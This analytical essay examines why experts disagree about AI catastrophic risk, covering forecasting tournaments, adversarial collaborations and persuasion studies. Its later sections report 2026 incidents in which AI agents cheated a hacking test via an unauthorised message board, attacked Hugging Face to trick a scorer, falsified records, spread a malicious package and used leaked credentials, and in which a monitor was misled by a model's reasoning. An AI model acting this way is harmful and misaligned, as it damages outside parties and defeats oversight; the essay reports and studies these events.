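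The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, so each statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

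Even this weak link might come mostly from a few people. About 9% of the experts were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study. They disagreed about 1.5 standard deviations more strongly than the others that the risks were overstated. If they were also 1.8 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, those two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.22, with no link among the other 91%. The correlation among only the academics would be more informative.

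If the link is real, it has three possible explanations. Knowing more about the subject may make people worry, which is closest to Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Worry may come first and lead people to read about the subject. Or some other trait may cause both, such as a taste for abstract thought experiments or the receptiveness in the drop-out model.

| Data | If knowledge persuades | If worry leads to reading | If a third trait causes both |
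|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign the reading at random | Readers become more worried | Worry doesn't change | Worry doesn't change |
| Researchers follow newcomers for several years | Familiarity rises first | Worry rises first | The trait, measured at the start, predicts both |
| Researchers compare people who are alike in the trait | The link remains | The link remains | The link disappears |

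Field tried a small version of the first test. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings: three warnings about technology or AI and an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but he found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each reading. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a shift of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The readings also took only a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for studying the subject.

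A better experiment would assign people a several-week course that includes the strongest sceptical material as well as the warnings, and would follow up with those who drop out. Even if the course made people more worried, that wouldn't prove the danger is real, because a one-sided reading list can persuade people of something false.

Some sceptics are well informed. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports that 90% of its 22 interviewees had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least 100. The interviewer accepted only people who doubted the risk or thought the movement overrated it, so the interviews can't show how common informed sceptics are. Some interviewees thought AI safety was overrated only because enough talented people were already working on it, which is not an argument that the danger is small.

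### Philosophers of religion

In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, about 72% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments for God's existence best, so their agreement might show that the arguments are good. But religious people also have more reason to choose the subject. For selection to explain the whole gap, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to enter and stay in the field.

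Such a ratio is plausible in a field that attracts people because of their faith. Helen De Cruz surveyed academic philosophers of religion for *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018) and concluded that factors such as upbringing influence their philosophical views. Many were religious before they trained, and those who changed their minds moved in both directions. The specialists' theism is therefore weak evidence about whether studying the arguments leads people to believe. Their changes of mind are better evidence, as long as the survey also reaches people who left the field.

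Before-and-after surveys would help settle the dispute about CFAR's workshops, and they could provide the same evidence about AI safety programmes. If most participants already put the risk at 30% when they applied, their agreement afterwards would reflect who applied. If their estimates had ranged from 1% to 50% and then moved towards the same figure, the programme would have changed their minds, and an outsider could then ask whether it had presented both sides fairly.

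### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Consensus* (2003) that agreement indicates knowledge when the group is large, uncoerced, and so varied that shared knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. If the members share a bias or an interest, that might explain the agreement instead.

Boaz Miller set out three conditions for a knowledge-based consensus in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). The people who agree should mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence should seem to support the conclusion, and the group should be socially diverse. Without the first condition, people may only appear to agree, and without the other two, they may agree because of a shared error.

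The worried community has shared terms, since its members have spent years developing a common vocabulary, but it lacks variety. Many members read the same forum, rely on the same funders and joined because the same arguments convinced them. One of the sceptics interviewed within effective altruism suspected an echo chamber, because many of the arguments seemed to come from a few thinkers, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and people outside the movement did not seem to reach the same beliefs by themselves. Nobody forces members to agree, but the career incentives described earlier may put some pressure on them to do so. Agreement among AI company staff who think the danger is manageable has similar weaknesses, since they share an employer and often a financial interest.

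AI researchers at large are a bigger and more varied group. The UCL respondents alone worked in 92 countries. But they interpret key terms inconsistently. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the answers should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. Given this 69-year gap, respondents probably don't share one clear idea of such machines when they estimate the risk from them.

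The surveyed researchers also disagree too much about the size of the risk to form a consensus on any particular figure. They come closest to agreeing on a weaker claim, that the possibility deserves attention. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A shared professional interest might explain this too, but it could also have the opposite effect. Researchers may play down a danger that threatens their field, or they may enjoy believing that their work could decide humanity's future. One interviewee called AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech" for the second reason. Agreement on the weaker claim still comes closer to meeting Tucker's conditions than the worried community's agreement does, because many who accept the claim had barely thought about AI risk before the survey.

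## What happens when people are made to hear the other side

Few people who answer surveys about AI risk have heard the whole case for it. The drop-out model predicts that if researchers chose people without regard to their views and kept all of them to the last argument, most would stay unconvinced. If most ended up worried instead, drop-out would be a poor explanation for the agreement among people who know the arguments well. No study has met both conditions, but a few have partly met them.

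### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, including 32 on AI. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for explaining them well.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those who predicted those forecasts most accurately scored highest.

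According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

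The superforecasters came fairly close to meeting the first condition, because they had earned that title by predicting other things, but they did not come close to meeting the second. About 19% of them dropped out, as did 51% of the experts, and those who stayed did not have to take part in the later discussions between the two groups. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. The superforecasters did not change their views, which fits the drop-out model, but they may not have heard the full case.

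The experts were a less neutral sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Drop-out could cause this mistake, because someone who mostly meets people who stayed in the debate will think the worry is more common than it is. But people on any side of a question may assume others agree with them.

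Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of the AI experts by this measure, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24%. That group had only five people, so this is weak evidence that the best forecasters were the least worried. The superforecasters' scoring advantage came from predicting one another, which may only show that they knew one another's opinions.

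Part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the chance of extinction if AI that can replace human labour arrives by 2070. Superforecasters put it at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' when the question assumed nothing about AI's arrival, but 2.3 times as high for extinction by 2200 when it assumed arrival by 2070.

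### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks on the question.

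The sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the worried group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely for safety researchers and others who knew the subject.

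Both groups therefore fail the drop-out model's first condition. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament about these risks without being persuaded, and anyone whose estimate it had raised above 1% was ineligible. If they resisted persuasion again, that is weak evidence of how a random group would respond. A funder of AI safety trusted the worried participants to present its concerns, so they were likely well informed and firmly convinced.

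The project came much closer to the second condition. The organisers paid participants by the hour and arranged a private call between a sceptic and a worried participant every two weeks. Moderators led most of the calls, and participants had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Participants also argued on an online forum.

The preparation was one-sided, however. The organisers asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material its staff had recommended. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. The worried group had no matching reading list from the sceptics. The project therefore tested the arguments for danger more strongly than the arguments for reassurance.

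| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast, before and after | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% |
| Mean forecast, before and after | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

The count of sceptics who raised their forecasts leaves out one who was only correcting a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved in either direction. Moving from their final median to the worried group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, whereas the sceptics' median moved by a ratio of 1.2.

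Even the worried group's small shift owed little to the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had responded more strongly to AI since the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that left most people alive, which the project did not count because its definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years. The project had no comparison group that made forecasts without discussions, so nobody can say how much the participants would have changed their forecasts anyway.

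### Did they understand each other?

After the project, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The worried group's account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both included the number of steps needed for extinction, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. The sceptics also reproduced most of the worried group's case, including the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless.

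A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right. The omission matters because multiplying probabilities favours whichever outcome is treated as the default. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 33%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with the same probability, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making this argument, so the sceptics may have left it out because they rarely heard it.

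People can also summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants thought the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. A harder test would have judges read anonymous summaries and guess which came from people who believed them. Still, the summaries make it unlikely that ignorance of the arguments explains a gap this large.

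### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers chose the most promising for forecasting. A good crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate a lot and which they think has a reasonable chance of going either way. For each group, the best crux that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like its members would change their minds.

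For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. For the worried group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate had halved. The median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6% if the researchers said so and raise it to about 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic would not react to the alignment researchers, while the worried group would give some weight to the superforecasters.

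Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that people expect their trusted peers to change their minds only for a good reason. That expectation is sensible, but it can mislead people when doubters leave the field. A worried researcher who watches colleagues for signs of doubt will then see steady agreement and conclude that no good counter-evidence has appeared. The project's questions avoid this problem because they are about particular people, who still count if they leave.

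The participants also agreed that one crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

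No one could have expected a single question to move the sceptics far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because their current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates.

Over longer periods the groups were closer. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. An outsider who hears someone called a "sceptic" should therefore ask whether that person doubts that AI will be dangerous or only that it will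 be dangerous soon.

### Why neither side moved

One commenter on the institute's summary blamed the arguments, writing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, the commenter wrote, it probably isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter also thought the worried group had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

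The superforecasters' records deserve less weight than the commenter gave them. Most of the evidence about their skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. The worried participants also heard the sceptics' best arguments and mostly cited other reasons for changing their views. If failing to persuade people shows that an argument is weak, the reassuring arguments look weak too.

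Karger and colleagues favoured a psychological explanation for the 2022 result. They argued that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing all the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, especially on questions so distant that they would not soon be proved wrong. One participant in that tournament also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. On this explanation, the result is more evidence about the people than about the arguments. However, the sceptics in the 2023 project named observations that would raise their estimates tenfold. If one of these were made, their reaction would show whether they were as open to evidence as they said.

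A third possibility is that the two groups trust different kinds of reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both are historical generalisations, and eight weeks of discussion about AI would not settle which one applies.

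Whether this is a real difference in outlook depends on how the same people reason about other subjects. One commenter suspected special pleading if the worried group trusts long arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. Researchers could test this by giving both groups multi-step arguments on subjects such as economics or epidemiology, where the outcomes are already known. They could then compare how much each group trusts the arguments and how often it is right.

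Adversarial collaborations, too, often change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The survey included only people who finished, so it may overstate how well such projects go. Still, the results suggest that a stalemate over AI risk isn't a sign that the dispute is unusually irrational.

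### An evening at Harvard

Opinions shifted much more in just over an hour at a public event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

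*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

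| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

In the experts' row, two people moved down and eight did not move. If people who change their answers are equally likely to move either way, both would move down a quarter of the time. People who knew the subject well had less to learn from a short talk, so their smaller movements are also unsurprising.

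The first survey is more relevant to the drop-out model. If later arguments convince only people who were receptive to earlier ones, those who know the most should start out the most worried, as in the five-round example. In the survey, people who had heard more arguments did not start with significantly higher estimates. But everyone had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so the people least receptive to the idea were probably missing at every level of familiarity.

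The event is a poor guide to what a random audience would do. It had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

Drop-out also affected the study itself. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. Among the 89 who answered both, 29 (33%) raised their estimates. If none of the other 40 did so, the share of all 129 would be 22%, and if all of them did, it would be 53%.

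The choice of material can also affect how newcomers respond. In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences. These researchers preferred technical pieces written for people in their field to more philosophical ones. A random sample is better than the Harvard audience, but the pilot measured opinions of the readings rather than lasting changes in views on the risk. It does show that a researcher may reject one presentation of the case without rejecting the case itself.

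### Whether facts do the persuading

If people at such events respond to a confident speaker or a good story, their change of mind is poor evidence of how good the arguments are. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied this problem by having Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Earlier experiments had found that these conversations substantially weakened people's beliefs, and the new ones removed possible causes of that effect one at a time.

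The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think the AI is human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on who they believe is making the argument.

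This makes it harder to believe that people with strong opinions simply ignore evidence. It also fits what the sceptics in the 2023 project said, that theory didn't move them but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. But the comparison is limited, because many conspiracy theories conflict with plenty of checkable facts, while the central claims about AI risk concern systems that don't exist yet. A sceptic may stay unconvinced because the facts are unavailable for now, whether or not the danger is real.

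Being persuaded by facts does not protect people from selection either. The AI in these experiments argued only one side of each question, as an advocate would. To learn whether the facts favour one side, people have to hear the best arguments from both.

### The missing experiment

A decisive test of the drop-out model would start with people who don't know what the study is about. Researchers could invite 1,600 people with technical or scientific training to take a paid course on an unnamed subject, record their views on many topics, and assign them at random to four groups of 400. One group would hear the case for danger, another the case for reassurance, and a third both cases in random order. The fourth would study something unrelated, to show how much the news alone changes opinions.

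*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) is a partial precedent. The researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared debate with advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer only half the time. They could score people's accuracy because they knew the answers. A study of AI risk couldn't do that for the main question, so it would need to include some narrower disputes that later events will settle.

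The hardest part would be preparing the two cases. Worried researchers have spent years developing theirs, and a reassuring case written in two weeks would lose simply because less work had gone into it. The organisers would have to pay capable sceptics to work on their case for perhaps a year or two, with access to the other side's replies. Each side should approve its own final version, and both versions should suit the same audience, since readers react partly to style.

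Each case would come in five rounds. After every round, participants would say whether it convinced them and whether they would normally have stopped there, but they would receive most of their payment only if they finished. This would let researchers observe the people who usually drop out. In the earlier example with a receptive minority, 84% of those who had accepted the first four rounds accepted the fifth. If everyone had to hear all five rounds, only 31% of those who rejected the first would accept the fifth, and the overall share accepting it would be 36%, the same as in round one.

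If the real results looked like that, drop-out would explain much of the agreement among people who know the later arguments. If acceptance across the whole group instead rose from 36% in the first round to 70% in the fifth, the later arguments would be more convincing even to people who would normally have left, and drop-out would explain much less. With 400 people in a group, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, small enough to tell these results apart. The groups that heard the reassuring case would show whether drop-out also inflates agreement with that case.

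The organisers would also need to ask everyone again after six months and after two years, including people who had lost interest. If an opinion fades once the course ends, it may have depended on the speaker or the other participants. A lasting opinion could still be mistaken, but by then participants would have had time to look for objections that neither side had raised.

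## Checking the arguments against later events

A forum's readers can't change how an event turns out by ignoring a good argument. If people on both sides say beforehand how likely the event is, an outsider can compare their forecasts with the outcome without having to judge the reasoning behind them.

Suppose one group gives an event a 40% chance and another gives it 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the first group's model of the world. If it doesn't, the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of the second group's. The outsider can multiply the ratios from several events if the events are independent.

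Choosing which forecasts to score after seeing the results reintroduces selection. Suppose two groups are equally accurate and, out of 20 events, ten favour each group by 2 to 1. The complete record is even, but a supporter who scores only five of the events that favour one group gets 32 to 1 in its favour. Vague predictions also let supporters choose what counts as a success. Almost any surprise could confirm "AI will behave in ways its makers didn't intend". For a fair test, somebody has to fix the questions, the deadlines and the full list of forecasts in advance.

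### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 that had resolved by then. The table gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The first three concern scores on standard tests of AI models.

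| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Treating the four results as one observation and using each group's average probability gives a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying the four separate ratios gives 65 to 1, which is far too high because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results.

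Someone who wanted to discredit specialists could score only the climate questions instead. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

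Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Superforecasters' accuracy in this tournament therefore lends little support to their low estimates of extinction risk, and AI experts' smaller errors about AI progress lend little support to their high ones. With only 38 questions, though, the institute could have missed a modest correlation.

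### Why being right about progress is not enough

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on whether very capable AI arrives and on what happens if it does. Test scores are mostly evidence about whether it will arrive. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both groups put the chance of such AI by 2100 at about 90%, so they disagreed mainly about how soon it would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

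Learning that they had been wrong about timing would bring the superforecasters only partly into line with the AI experts. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters surveyed after the 2022 tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Assuming that AI can replace human labour by 2070, their estimate was 1%, more than four times as high but still well below the AI experts' 6%.

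Human survival is no test of the disagreement either. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and the AI experts' was 0.02%. If humanity reaches 2031, that will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1. An outsider can therefore dismiss the claim that the worried side has been refuted because nothing terrible has happened yet, unless that side had predicted something terrible by now.

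Some questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence about timing. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 9 to 1.

### Where the worried side was wrong

The worried side does not have a consistently better record on AI progress. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to solve one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The sceptics' median was 20% and the worried group's was 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The sceptics did better on this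 question, having given the outcome twice the probability that the worried group did.

The result should have little effect on either group's estimate of the risk. In 2023 the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's figures were 20% and about 24%, so its members would on balance have found the result slightly reassuring.

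The worried group also underestimated how strongly governments and the public would react to AI, and one member lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Yet when Rosenberg and colleagues asked members how particular policies would affect their estimates, they often expected little change.

The worried group may have erred in the other direction on regulation. It gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the sceptics gave 10%. In December 2026 Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law. The worried group could still be right, but if the deadline passes without such a rule, the ratio will be 4.5 to 1 in the sceptics' favour.

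People are also unreliable at predicting how an event would change their views. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 to 37%. When the organisers asked for about an hour's thought, the median fell to 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If either side reacts to an event differently from how it said it would, outsiders should not assume bad faith.

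### The break-ins of 2026

The clearest test for the 2023 sceptics was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics put it at 1%. Such a finding would therefore favour the worried group's model by 25 to 1, while the lack of one by that date would favour the sceptics' model by only 1.3 to 1.

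Events in 2026 partly matched what the arguments predicted. In July, OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to obtain a secret string. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

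Anthropic disclosed four smaller incidents, all in hacking exercises. The company had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

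| Earlier claim | What happened in 2026 | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI will seek resources and access, whatever its goal | OpenAI's agents sought credentials and shared infrastructure; Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number | Yes |
| AI will try to keep itself running | Some OpenAI agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others | No |
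| AI will develop goals that conflict with its makers' | OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to pass their test; Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task | Weak |
| AI will deceive the people overseeing it | OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, but seldom to deceive humans; Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Partial |
| People will build adequate safeguards (a sceptical claim) | Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning, but its newer live monitors reliably catch the behaviour | Partial |

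A researcher worried about AI risk could object to the second row because, according to the theory of instrumental convergence, survival is useful only when it serves some other goal. An agent that stops running in order to help its group cheat would therefore be consistent with the theory. But if self-preservation and self-sacrifice are both consistent with the theory, neither is strong evidence for it.

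The first row is better evidence, because nobody had asked the agents to break into outside companies. But it doesn't distinguish the two sides well, because someone who expects AI to remain an unreliable tool could also have predicted that agents under pressure to score well would cheat recklessly. The incidents count most against the view that AI systems would never take harmful steps their users hadn't requested.

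Later events gave mixed support to the sceptics' claim about safeguards. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse in the real world. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

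Neither investigation reported the full set of abilities in the sceptics' test. Greenblatt describes agents acquiring access, but none that copied itself or resisted being switched off, and some of Anthropic's models tried to stop their task. A sceptic could therefore decline to raise their estimate tenfold without being inconsistent. But the incidents could reasonably raise their probability that METR will report those abilities by 2030. If that probability rose from 1% to 20%, and they still put the risk at 1% if METR reports them and 0.1% if it doesn't, their overall risk estimate should rise from about 0.11% to 0.28%.

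The project's figures for the sceptics date from 2023, so they don't show whether the sceptics have changed their views since. The sceptics' own best crux is whether the median superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, which is still unknown. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the worried group 30%. Even a clear demonstration might not settle the dispute. One sceptic warned that a positive finding by METR could be a "Yes, but only barely", and that it would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

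### The ape-language comparison

Before these incidents, much of the evidence about dangerous AI behaviour came from experiments designed to elicit it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some researchers reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that many of its signs imitated what its teachers had just signed.

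Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming was in danger of repeating three mistakes made by ape researchers, who had been too quick to attribute human traits to animals, had relied too much on anecdotes, and had lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues also raised the problem of selection, because most of the scheming studies came from a small, close-knit group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon.

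The 2026 investigations partly answer the charge about anecdotes. Greenblatt reports that agents faked the output of their commands in over 7% of the transcripts examined, though the fakes were all easily noticed tests. Anthropic also ran the kind of control that the early ape studies lacked. It restarted its models partway through an incident, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

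The charge about human traits is harder to answer. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and accepted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. Some readers went further than the investigators in attributing human traits to agents. One OpenAI agent had refused to join the attack, calling it "malicious", and a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour virtuous agents.

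Psychological language matters less for judging the damage than for predicting what future systems will do. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package regardless of what Mythos 5 believed. But a model that acts because it misreads its surroundings calls for different precautions from one that does the same thing with accurate information.

### Who chose the evidence

Companies hold most of the records of how their AI systems behave, so the public also gets a filtered account of incidents. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after July 13. The investigators took no payment, but they couldn't assess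 OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. Someone in the LessWrong discussion complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation.

Anthropic investigated itself first, though it has also given METR access for a separate inquiry. Its initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the model probably had no chance to break into anything in most of those transcripts. A more useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which a model could have attacked an outside system, including those in which it did not.

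Alarming evidence can also get more attention than reassuring evidence. A break-in makes the news, while thousands of uneventful runs do not, and someone who sees only the break-ins can't tell how common they are. METR and Redwood also both belong to the community whose arguments are in question.

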